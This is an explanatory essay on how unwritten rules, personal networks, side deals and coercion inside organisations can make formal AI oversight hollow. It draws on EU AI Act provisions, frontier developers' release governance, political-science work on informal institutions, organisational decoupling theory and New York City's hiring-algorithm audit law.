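# How informal power inside organisations can undermine formal AI oversight

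## What do formal AI oversight rules require, and who must carry them out?

AI oversight means checking artificial intelligence systems, and how people use them, for errors and harms. An overseer is any person or body whose job is to do this, such as a caseworker who reviews an algorithm's recommendation, a risk officer at the company that built the algorithm, or a committee of directors.

Overseers get their position mainly from formal institutions, which are rules written down openly and communicated through official channels, such as a statute or a company's release policy. Unwritten rules, personal ties, favours and fear also influence decisions in organisations, and can determine the outcome of a decision that the written rules assign to the overseer. A company can then comply fully with its oversight policy even though the overseer has no effect on what the company does. The European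 Union's AI Act is among the most detailed sets of formal oversight rules.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and sets many duties for those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's introductory guide, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. The duties fall on providers, which develop or commission a system and place it on the market, and on deployers, which use it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and the firm that made the tool is the provider.

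Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* traces this design to European product safety law and stresses that the Act treats AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. This matters for oversight because product law mainly governs whether a machine is safe to sell, and regulates its later use in the workplace in only a few respects.

Article 9 obliges the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* (online text, as amended to July 2026) sets out the steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It estimates and evaluates the risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse. Once the system is on the market, the provider also evaluates any further risks found in the monitoring data. It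 then designs out risks where technically feasible, controls those that remain, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Before sale, the provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it fixed in advance.

Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after risk management measures "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges it. That person could be an engineer, a risk officer, or a product manager with a launch deadline. Article 17 partly fills this gap. As Kaminski and Selbst note, the quality management system it requires must include an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. A provider must therefore record who is responsible for risk management, but it can still choose someone whose own position would suffer if they judged the risk unacceptable.

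Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. A department head pressuring a reviewer to accept the system's output is hardly a risk of that kind, although the provider must consider the setting in which it expects people to use the system.

Article 14 binds the provider too. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, from the same edition, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider may build the means into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The overseers must then be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

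- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, or overtrust in AI outputs, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) glosses the term;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide against using the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

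Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, has an extra safeguard. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators can drop the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

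### What the Act leaves to the organisation

An overseer who has learned how a credit-scoring model fails still knows it after her manager stops listening to her. She keeps her competence and training, but other people in the organisation grant her authority and support and can take them back. Article 14's powers to override and stop a system also depend on other people. A provider can supply a stop button that works, but whether a junior caseworker with a backlog dares to press it depends on people in the caseworker's own organisation. The duty to suspend a risky system falls on the deployer as an organisation, so an overseer who thinks the system is dangerous still has to convince someone who can act on the deployer's behalf.

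Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires overseers to be independent of the unit that wants the system's output. Neither gives them a reporting line to the board, caps their caseload, or forbids superiors from demoting or dismissing them for overriding too often. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives data protection officers stronger protections. Under its Article 38, an organisation may not instruct its officer on how to perform the role, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing it, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but an overseer who rejects a machine's recommendation is doing her ordinary job and may have no breach to report.

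It seems fair to read "authority" in Article 26(2) as something a person lacks if her boss can punish her for an override, and a court may one day adopt that reading. Early practice seems to fall short of it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a warning that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies the article. This is a practitioner's observation, not a survey finding, but it shows how little an organisation might do to try to meet the duty.

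Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text, places additional duties on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. Before first using a system, with some exceptions, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights, describe how they will implement human oversight, and set out their governance and complaints arrangements. They must then notify the market surveillance authority, so it learns what arrangements they intend to have.

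Enforcement also relies on trust. Kaminski and Selbst explain that providers of most high-risk systems outside existing product law may certify their own compliance, but must keep the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of annual revenue. An injured person can complain to an authority but has no right to sue under the Act. Kaminski and Selbst describe the system as a whole as relatively light-touch and heavily reliant on good faith.

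### Why nobody has a compliance record yet

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and policing. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are ready. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) still gave the same dates on 3 December 2026.

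The standards are late, which was one reason for the postponement. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drafts on risk management and human oversight had not reached public enquiry in early 2026. Providers therefore have little official detail on what effective oversight would look like.

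Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. There is no record of compliance with Article 26(2) yet, and there will be none before the end of 2027. Evidence on how informal power affects such duties has to come from other oversight regimes, experiments and AI companies.

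### Frontier developers and the American rules

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have set up their own oversight process. They publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they promise once a model reaches a given capability level. Staff run the tests and write up the results. An internal advisory group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, an executive decides on release, and a board committee oversees the process.

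Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept whatever risk remains. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and the same leadership appoints the group's members. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Both documents specify who judges the residual risk, which Article 9 leaves open.

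A board committee can act only on the information it receives. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Digital Governance After the AI Act* recommends that boards assign AI to a named committee, hold one senior executive accountable for it, and expect management to define which incidents are reported to directors. It also warns of boards that receive polished presentations on AI ethics but little concrete information about incidents or gaps in controls. If management both decides which incidents to report and writes the reports, directors may have full formal authority over a release but learn of a problem too late to use it.

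Several American states have begun to impose legal duties on such arrangements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures its implementation, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law lets each company choose who decides on a release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois places a duty on the individual overseer. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 forbids licensed therapists to let AI generate treatment plans that they have not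 reviewed and approved themselves.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary federal agreement that companies can ignore without breaking the law. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

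### A right to intervene and the power to do so

These rules all grant formal rights to override, recommend, review or reverse, but having a right does not guarantee being able to use it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer reduces risk effectively only if she has the causal power to make a relevant difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent the harm. Without causal power, she is only an observer. She may also have what they call "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to influence the system. Their examples are a broken stop button and an environment in which people disregard the overseer's actions by default. An engineer can find the broken button by inspecting the system, but that inspection won't show that people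 disregard the overseer.

According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), whether an employment system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidance depends on its actual influence on decisions. Having a human formally make the final choice is not enough to exempt it.

Oversight is hollow when people carry out and record its steps but those steps cannot change the outcome. The test is what would have happened if the overseer had objected, which is hard to establish from a file in which she never did. Oversight can be bad without being hollow, as when a reviewer studies a case properly but gets it wrong, and might have stopped the harm with better information. A long run of approvals does not prove that oversight is hollow, since the system may have been right each time.

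Informal power can undermine formal AI oversight in several ways. One involves informal networks, the personal ties through which people share advice, favours and information. For example, a few people who trust one another may agree on a release over dinner, and the committee then ratifies it on Monday. The committee members still vote, but they no longer affect the decision, and they may also have lost access to information they needed. Another is the side deal, a private bargain, spoken or tacit, in which an overseer or other duty-holder relaxes a rule in return for a benefit. The overseer could still act but no longer wants to. A third is coercion, in which superiors or colleagues deter an overseer who may strongly want to object by threatening, for example, dismissal or a stalled career.

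The fourth route, the capture of intermediaries, lies partly outside the organisation. Regulators and the public often rely on third parties such as auditors, certifiers and model evaluators to check compliance. These intermediaries are captured when they serve the interests of the company they are supposed to check, which may also be paying them. Any of the four routes can leave the paperwork intact, so an inspector who asked for the records might well find a trained reviewer, a dated signature and a completed risk assessment.

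## What is an informal institution, and when does it defeat a formal rule?

A written rule can stay in force while an unwritten one determines what people do. Argentina's constitution guaranteed Supreme Court justices security of tenure, but people widely expected each incoming government to stack the court, and the justices responded to that expectation more regularly than to the guarantee. In *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, Helmke and Levitsky (2003) use this case from Helmke's own research to argue that political scientists who study only written rules miss many of the incentives people face.

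Institutions here are rules that structure social interaction by shaping and constraining behaviour. Formal institutions are openly codified. Informal institutions are socially shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels.

Some scholars instead call state rules formal and society's rules informal. Helmke and Levitsky reject this because it overlooks unwritten rules inside ministries and courts, and because parties, churches and other private bodies have official rules too. On their definition, an AI company's release policy is a formal institution even though no parliament passed it. The political scientist Hans-Joachim Lauth, in *Rule of Law and Informal Institutions* (2021), counts private contracts and the rules of associations as formal when the state protects them. By that standard, a voluntary safety policy might not qualify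 until a statute such as California's obliges the company to follow it. Helmke and Levitsky's definition seems better suited to companies, since employees treat the policy as official whether or not a statute backs it.

### What an informal institution is not

"Informal institution" could easily become a name for everything the written rules fail to explain, so Helmke and Levitsky exclude four things.

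A weak formal institution is different from an informal institution. If nobody enforces a company's review policy, the policy is weak, but staff may simply be doing as they like rather than following an unwritten rule. Helmke and Levitsky illustrate the difference with Guillermo O'Donnell's work on Latin American democracies. Some presidents abused their powers because the formal checks on them were too weak to stop them. Clientelism, in which politicians trade jobs and favours for political support, is an informal institution because the people involved know what they owe one another.

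They also exclude mere regularities in behaviour. In an example they borrow from Daniel Brinks, people take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, but take off their hats in church because there is a norm, so only taking off the hat involves an institution. Graft is an institution where superiors organise it or officials expect it of one another, but not where underpaid officials each decide on their own to steal.

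Culture is broader than an informal institution, which Helmke and Levitsky define by shared expectations rather than shared values. A safety reviewer may privately think her company releases models too fast and still know exactly what her colleagues expect of her. Helmke and Levitsky also separate rules from the groups that follow them. Clans and mafias are informal organisations, and so is a circle of friends who have worked together since a company's founding. A rule within that circle, such as "Don't embarrass a founder in a meeting", could be an informal institution.

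### When "never hold up a launch" is a rule

Suppose the safety reviewers at an AI company have approved forty releases in a row. This doesn't prove that they follow an informal rule never to hold up a launch. The models may all have been safe, or each reviewer may have independently found it easier to sign before the weekend. The reviewers may also sincerely believe in releasing models quickly, which is a value rather than a rule.

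A pattern of behaviour among reviewers becomes an informal institution if they share an expectation that anyone who delays a launch will suffer for it, and somebody would in fact punish a reviewer who did. Helmke and Levitsky's examples of informal enforcement range from hostile remarks, gossip and ostracism to violence. At a company, the penalty might be milder than dismissal, such as colleagues no longer inviting the reviewer to planning meetings. Lauth requires the sanction to come from outside the person, so a guilty conscience doesn't count. He calls a pattern with no such sanction a practice or a convention.

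Successful informal rules are hard to recognise because when every reviewer obeys, there is no punishment to see. One vindictive manager isn't an institution until other people learn what to expect from her. Reviewers might also be wrong about the danger and stay silent for fear of a penalty that no manager intended to impose.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Reviewers who sign because they are exhausted need more time, but those who sign because they would lose their colleagues' goodwill by objecting need protection. A training course won't change what happens to them after they object.

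### The test of whether it matters

Helmke and Levitsky don't think every unwritten rule deserves study. Their test compares the results of a formal institution (FI) with and without a particular informal institution (II). If the result is the same, X, in both cases, an analyst can ignore the informal rule. It matters if adding it changes the result to Y:

- FI without II = X
- FI with II = Y

Two hypothetical hospitals use the same diagnostic tool and give doctors the same written right to override it. At the first, doctors override the tool when they think it is wrong. At the second, doctors who do so get a reputation for being difficult, so most have stopped, and more of the tool's mistakes reach patients.

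Helmke and Levitsky point out that if a researcher credits every such difference to an informal rule, the term becomes a label for any difference the formal rules don't explain. The second hospital might differ just because it has fewer doctors and longer queues. The researcher therefore also has to show what the doctors expect, which group the rule covers, and how its members communicate and enforce it.

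### Four ways informal rules meet formal ones

Informal rules often help formal ones. Building on earlier work by Lauth, Helmke and Levitsky classify informal rules by whether people routinely comply with the formal rule and enforce it, and by whether the goals people pursue through the informal rule are compatible with the results they expect from the formal one.

| | Effective formal rule | Ineffective formal rule |
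|---|---|---|
| **Compatible goals** | Complementary | Substitutive |
| **Conflicting goals** | Accommodating | Competing |

Complementary informal rules fill gaps in formal rules that already work. The US Senate has unwritten "folkways" such as courtesy and specialisation, and the political scientist Donald Matthews thought it could hardly operate in its present form without them. Suppose a policy requires a committee to review an AI system's safety tests but sets no deadline for sending it the results. By custom, engineers send them a week before the review, and the committee complains about any team that doesn't.

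Substitutive rules do what a formal rule was meant to do but hasn't. In Mexico in the 1990s, the electoral courts lacked credibility, so national officials and the opposition National Action Party settled disputed elections through gentlemen's agreements called *concertacesiones*. A hypothetical AI company might have an incident-reporting inbox that nobody reads, so staff take faults to a respected engineer who gets them fixed, and they think badly of anyone who keeps a fault quiet. Helmke and Levitsky warn that substitutes can also keep formal institutions weak, because they give some people an interest in keeping the substitute. The engineer might enjoy being indispensable, and her fixes make it less urgent to have someone read the inbox.

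Accommodating rules let people follow the letter of a formal rule while violating its spirit. People turn to them when they dislike the results of an effective formal rule but can't change it or openly break it. After Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, Chile's governing coalition inherited a constitution with a very powerful presidency and an electoral system ill-suited to a broad alliance. Its leaders couldn't change the constitution, so they shared power through informal procedures. In a hypothetical AI company, management might strictly enforce a safety review for every "new model". Product teams dislike the wait, so they come to an understanding that most releases are "updates". Everything called a new model still gets its review, but most releases avoid it. If a team calls such a release a "new model", it draws management's attention to what the other teams call updates, and those teams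 object.

When a formal and an informal rule compete, a person has to break one to follow the other. Robert Price found that most civil servants he studied in Ghana believed they would suffer socially, for example by losing standing in their community, if they put bureaucratic rules ahead of the duty to provide jobs and favours for their families and villages. Similarly, a benefits agency might require caseworkers to reject an algorithm's recommendation when it looks wrong, but never check whether they do. The unwritten rule might be to accept the recommendation, and caseworkers who break it might get the worst shifts.

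Competing informal rules defeat formal ones more directly, but accommodating rules may be harder for an inspector to detect, since the records will show compliance. Helmke and Levitsky note that accommodating rules can even make formal institutions more stable by reducing demands for change. That stability was arguably good in Chile, but in an AI company it might mean that the company keeps a safety review because it never delays anything.

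The categories overlap, as Helmke and Levitsky accept. Suppose a reviewer must complete a risk form and must also stop dangerous releases, but management enforces only the form. A custom of signing everything is then accommodating with respect to the form and competing with respect to the duty to stop releases. Much hollow oversight probably belongs on this boundary. It fits the typology poorly because the typology classes a formal rule as either effective or ineffective, while an organisation may enforce only part of a rule.

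### How informal rules emerge and change

People create some informal rules in reaction to formal ones. The custom of calling new models "updates", for example, exists only to avoid a review. Other informal rules, which Helmke and Levitsky call spontaneous, arise independently of the formal rule and often before it. Staff at an AI company may learn to defer to its founders years before it sets up a safety committee, and those who join the committee will probably still defer to them.

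An informal rule can develop from the bottom up, through repeated dealings among many people. Robert Ellickson studied cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, who had their own norms for settling disputes over straying animals and boundaries. A small elite can also design an informal rule from the top down, such as a private pact to share power.

Helmke and Levitsky are wary of explaining an informal rule by its benefits, which may explain why the rule lasts but not who made it or how. People usually make informal rules where power and resources are unequal, and the rules tend to create winners and losers, so Helmke and Levitsky expect conflict and coercion to play a part. If managers at an AI company say that quick approvals benefit everyone, it is worth asking whose bonus depends on the launch date and what happened to the last reviewer who asked for more time.

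An informal rule's origin affects how easily reformers can change it. Reactive rules tend to change when the formal rules that prompted them change. In 1974, for example, a reform of subcommittees in the US House of Representatives overrode older informal committee structures. Similarly, if an AI company required a review of every release, whatever its name, staff could no longer avoid review by calling a release an "update". Spontaneous rules are harder to change, and changes to electoral systems have often had very little effect on clientelism. Stronger enforcement can still weaken spontaneous rules, as federal enforcement weakened Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South.

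A government can also end the conflict by changing the formal rule to match the informal practice. Argentina's president Carlos Menem often used decree powers that the constitution hadn't given him. Opposition politicians wanted to regulate these powers, so they agreed to write a version of them into the 1994 constitution.

Some informal rules collapse quickly. Foot-binding in China lasted for centuries, then disappeared within a generation. Gerry Mackie argues, and Helmke and Levitsky agree, that families needed to know their daughters could still marry, and that reformers created a marriage market in which sons could marry women with natural feet. If reviewers at an AI company stay quiet mainly because each expects the others to, a credible agreement to object together might change their behaviour just as suddenly.

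### Latin America and Russia

O'Donnell had already argued in *Another Institutionalization* (1996) that many new democracies had two extremely important institutions, though political scientists wrongly described these countries as lacking institutions. One was elections, which were highly formalised but occasional. The other was particularism, his broad term for clientelism, which was informal, permanent and pervasive. AI release reviews are also occasional. A committee may meet only when a model is nearly ready, but its members work every day alongside the people who want to release it.

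In *Informal Institutions and Democracy* (2000), Lauth examined how different informal institutions exert influence, distinguishing clientelism, corruption, the threat of a coup, civil disobedience and customary law. The first three have milder counterparts inside companies: personal ties, side deals and threats to someone's career. *Formal and Informal Institutions* (Lauth 2004) added that informal institutions based on universal norms can support democracy, while strongly particularistic ones, which favour some people over others, can endanger it.

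Alena Ledeneva studies informal power in Russia and shows how it influences officials whose formal job is to decide independently. Russians call the wider system of unwritten rules and loyalties *sistema*. One feature is "telephone justice", which *Telefonnoe pravo (‘telephone justice’)* (Ledeneva, Šimić Banović and Curro, 2018) defines as informal influence or pressure on the judiciary. The written law was not the main problem. Interviewed by Carroll in *Is Russia’s judicial system reformable?*, Ledeneva praised the Russian constitution as exemplary.

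She told Carroll that oral commands from above play a part, but much of the pressure on judges needs no command. Judges depend on the chairmen of their courts and censor themselves. Before a judge is appointed, officials use informal interviews to convey the loyalties they expect. Courts have also recruited inexperienced judges, who would not know what to do without a hint from the chairman even if they had full independence.

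The sanction for breaking an informal rule becomes visible when someone disobeys. Ledeneva (2013) reports that Olga Kudeshkina lost her post as a judge in the Moscow City Court for not following informal commands. Kudeshkina later won her case at the European Court of Human Rights.

Changing the formal rules may do little against such a system. In the 1990s and 2000s, Russia and Ukraine had different formal judicial institutions, but *Politicians’ Capacity to Pressure the Courts* describes similar relationships between judges and politicians in both, including telephone commands and private communication about cases. The chapter traces these relationships to practices that survived from the Soviet period.

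Informal power also constrains leaders. Ledeneva (2013), in *Can Russia Modernise?*, argues that leaders gain control through networks that also lock them into informal deals and personal loyalties. Baez Camargo and Koechlin (2018), in *Informal governance comparative perspectives on co-optation, control and camouflage*, describe networks in Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda that recruit members through favours, discipline them through shaming and isolation, and hide behind formal facades. A safety committee could be such a facade.

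Even in Russia, informal pressure didn't decide everything. Kathryn Hendley, whom Ledeneva cites, analysed cases in the commercial courts and found that the decisions were mostly professional and showed little sign of informal influence. These courts were new, with newly recruited judges and work that required expertise. Powerful people may have had no interest in most of the cases, but Hendley's finding is still a good reason not to assume that a notorious example describes a whole system.

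### Does the framework work for companies?

Helmke and Levitsky write only about politics. Chile's leaders turned to unwritten rules because they couldn't change the constitution, but a chief executive who dislikes his company's safety policy can often just rewrite it. It isn't obvious why he would need an unwritten rule to get around it.

This objection is serious where the policy is voluntary. It is much weaker where the rule is a statute, because no company can amend Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Even a voluntary policy can be awkward to change once a company has published it and customers or regulators have come to rely on it. The company may prefer to keep the policy and depart from it in practice, which organisation theorists call decoupling. Most people who work under a policy also have no power to rewrite it, so a product manager facing a mandatory review is in roughly the same position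 as the Chilean politicians.

Companies also blur the line between formal and informal punishment. A manager can punish a reviewer through official measures such as a poor appraisal or a transfer, but Helmke and Levitsky's definition of an informal institution requires enforcement outside official channels. Kudeshkina's dismissal was an official act, yet it punished her for disobeying commands that had no official standing. Her case suggests that a reviewer's transfer can also enforce an informal rule, if the manager would never write the real reason on the form.

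Weak enforcement is a harder problem for the framework. A caseworker with far too many cases, whose decisions nobody checks, may approve nearly everything without any unwritten rule telling her to. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody needs an informal institution to explain why a company doesn't meet them today. Helmke and Levitsky acknowledged in 2003 that nearly all work on informal institutions was either abstract theory or single case studies. Their framework classifies cases but doesn't estimate how common each type is, in AI companies or elsewhere. When a company fails to carry out a review, neglect is probably the better first guess until there is evidence of a shared expectation and a sanction.

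Where that evidence exists, the framework explains why two organisations with the same written policy can treat an objection so differently, and why a stronger policy may not help. Ledeneva warned that any change in the formal rules gives people another constraint to deal with informally. If an AI company gave its reviewers a new power to pause releases, they might never use it.

Writing about the rule of law, Lauth similarly argues that a state can correct individual acts of corruption while they are sporadic, but has to change institutions once corruption or clientelism has become one. If an AI company replaces a reviewer who approved a dangerous model, that may solve the problem if she was careless, but if she was following an informal rule that her colleagues enforce, her successor will probably learn it too. Enforcing the formal rule more closely could help in both cases, provided that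 the enforcers check how reviewers reached their decisions as well as whether they signed the form.

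## Why do organisations adopt oversight rules that they do not follow?

Organisations often adopt a rule because outsiders expect them to have it, and the outsiders may never check whether anyone follows it. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner described a case in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), his study of an American gypsum plant. The plant banned smoking because its insurer wanted a ban. Neither managers nor workers had asked for the rule, so both groups ignored it except when an inspector was due, and neither minded when the other broke it. Gouldner called this "mock bureaucracy".

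AI oversight rules are rarely that unpopular. Some employees usually care about them a great deal, and companies spend significant money on staff and paperwork. It is less obvious why a company would pay for a safety review and then ignore it.

### Structures that earn trust

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed an explanation that organisation theorists still use. Earlier theorists, following Max Weber, had assumed that organisations set up departments, procedures and reporting lines because these are the best way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who studied organisations closely kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to control anything. If formal structures often fail to control the work, something else must help to explain why they spread.

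Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions and public opinion create shared ideas of what a responsible organisation looks like, such as the idea that a large firm has a personnel department. They call these ideas myths. A myth in their sense may be true, but people accept the structure as proper without checking whether it works.

An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings it money, support and protection from blame. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a company that employs economists because their analyses reassure investors, even if nobody reads or believes them. If the company's plans fail, its managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. No Smoking signs also help a company avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. An AI company could use a safety committee in the same way, showing its minutes to customers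 and, if there is an accident, to a court.

These structures can get in the way of the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, following them takes time, and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation that refused to adopt the structures would lose support. If it adopted them and then admitted that they don't suit its work, it would destroy the legitimacy it adopted them to get. Promising reform is little better, since it concedes that the present arrangements are inadequate.

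Meyer and Rowan think that organisations usually settle on decoupling, a lasting gap between stated policy and practice. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't inspect it closely. They keep goals vague, and data on results are no longer visible. Hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Staff solve practical problems informally, often by breaking the rules, so the organisation comes to value people who get along well with others. In an AI company, that could give more influence to an engineer who can settle a release with two phone calls than to a reviewer who insists on the procedure.

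Such an organisation depends on the assumption that everyone is acting in good faith. Colleagues avoid awkward questions and overlook anomalies. An inspection would suggest that somebody doubts their good faith, and it might expose the gap between rules and practice, so Meyer and Rowan expect these organisations to minimise inspection or turn it into a ceremony. Outsiders such as boards of trustees, accrediting agencies and governments often cooperate by accepting an organisation's credentials at face value, because checking would be less comfortable for them too.

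Meyer and Rowan deny that this is fraud. People who profess confidence in the organisation may also work hard behind the scenes to justify that confidence. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether society is worse off as a result.

Their argument applies best where results are hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has educated someone. AI oversight seems closer to the school. When a good safety review prevents an accident, the record shows no accident, just as it would after a useless review of a model that was already safe. However, the 1977 paper only sets out six propositions and suggests ways to test them. It does not test them.

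### Why some companies carry out their policies

Meyer and Rowan explain why organisations in general might decouple, but not why one company carries out a policy and a similar company doesn't. James Westphal and Edward Zajac used share buybacks to study that question in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001). A company that announces a plan to buy back its own shares often pleases investors before it has bought any, and some companies then buy few or none.

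Westphal and Zajac followed large American corporations over several years from the mid-1980s. Companies that announced a share buyback programme were more likely not to carry it out if their top executives had more power over the board, if they had network ties to other companies that had left programmes unexecuted, or if they had done so before themselves. The ties probably matter because directors who sit on several boards learn from one company that an announcement can bring most of the benefit on its own.

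Some of these cases may be innocent. A buyback programme usually permits a company to buy shares but doesn't oblige it to, and not buying may be sensible if the share price has risen. But prudence doesn't obviously explain why the gap was wider where executives dominated the board. The study is observational and concerns finance, so it can't show how often AI companies neglect their safety policies. It suggests that the balance of power between a chief executive and the directors is worth examining alongside the policy itself, especially where only the board can reverse a release decision.

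### Following a rule without achieving its purpose

A company can also follow its policy fully without achieving what the policy is for. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two gaps that earlier writers tended to treat as one. In policy-practice decoupling, people don't carry out the policy. For example, an AI company might promise to review every release but skip half of them. In means-ends decoupling, people carry out the policy, but it has little connection to the intended result. The company might review every release, but with tests that don't measure the harms it is worried about.

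Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling has become more common because funders, regulators and the public now demand more evidence that organisations do what they promise. An organisation under that pressure can't easily skip a review, but it can still hold one that makes no difference. Hollow oversight is usually means-ends decoupling of this kind. More documentation is unlikely to fix it, because the file can be complete even when the review was pointless, whereas a skipped review would leave a gap.

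The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended as protection against lawsuits. Some of these measures were symbolic compliance, meaning that they appeared to satisfy the law but didn't change decisions. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found that judges increasingly failed to notice when this was the case.

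*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to treat the presence of employers' anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked. Judges deferred most readily when the plaintiffs had little power. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because organisations help shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

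The same process could happen under the EU AI Act. If most deployers offer an organisational chart as proof of their overseers' authority, judges may come to regard such charts as normal good practice. This is a prediction by analogy, since no court has yet had the chance to consider the question. European judges and regulators may also be more demanding than the American judges in Edelman's sample.

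### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144, which took effect in New York City in July 2023, is one of the few AI oversight rules with a compliance record. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Each year, these employers must hire an independent auditor to measure the tool's racial and gender bias. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that the tool is in use.

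The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides the tool's selection rate for one group by its highest rate for any group. If a tool passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that the city's guidance doesn't require employers to act on the result. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply with this law. The legislators themselves left this gap between means and ends, although other discrimination laws still apply.

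*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked whether employers took even the required steps. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers in the final count, 18 had posted audit reports, 13 had posted notices, and 11 had posted both.

About 95 per cent of these employers may have been breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.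 An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The count has other limits. Many employers were included because they had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

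The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that line. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A plausible reason is that a poor ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. Wright and colleagues caution that their data can't prove that employers withheld bad results.

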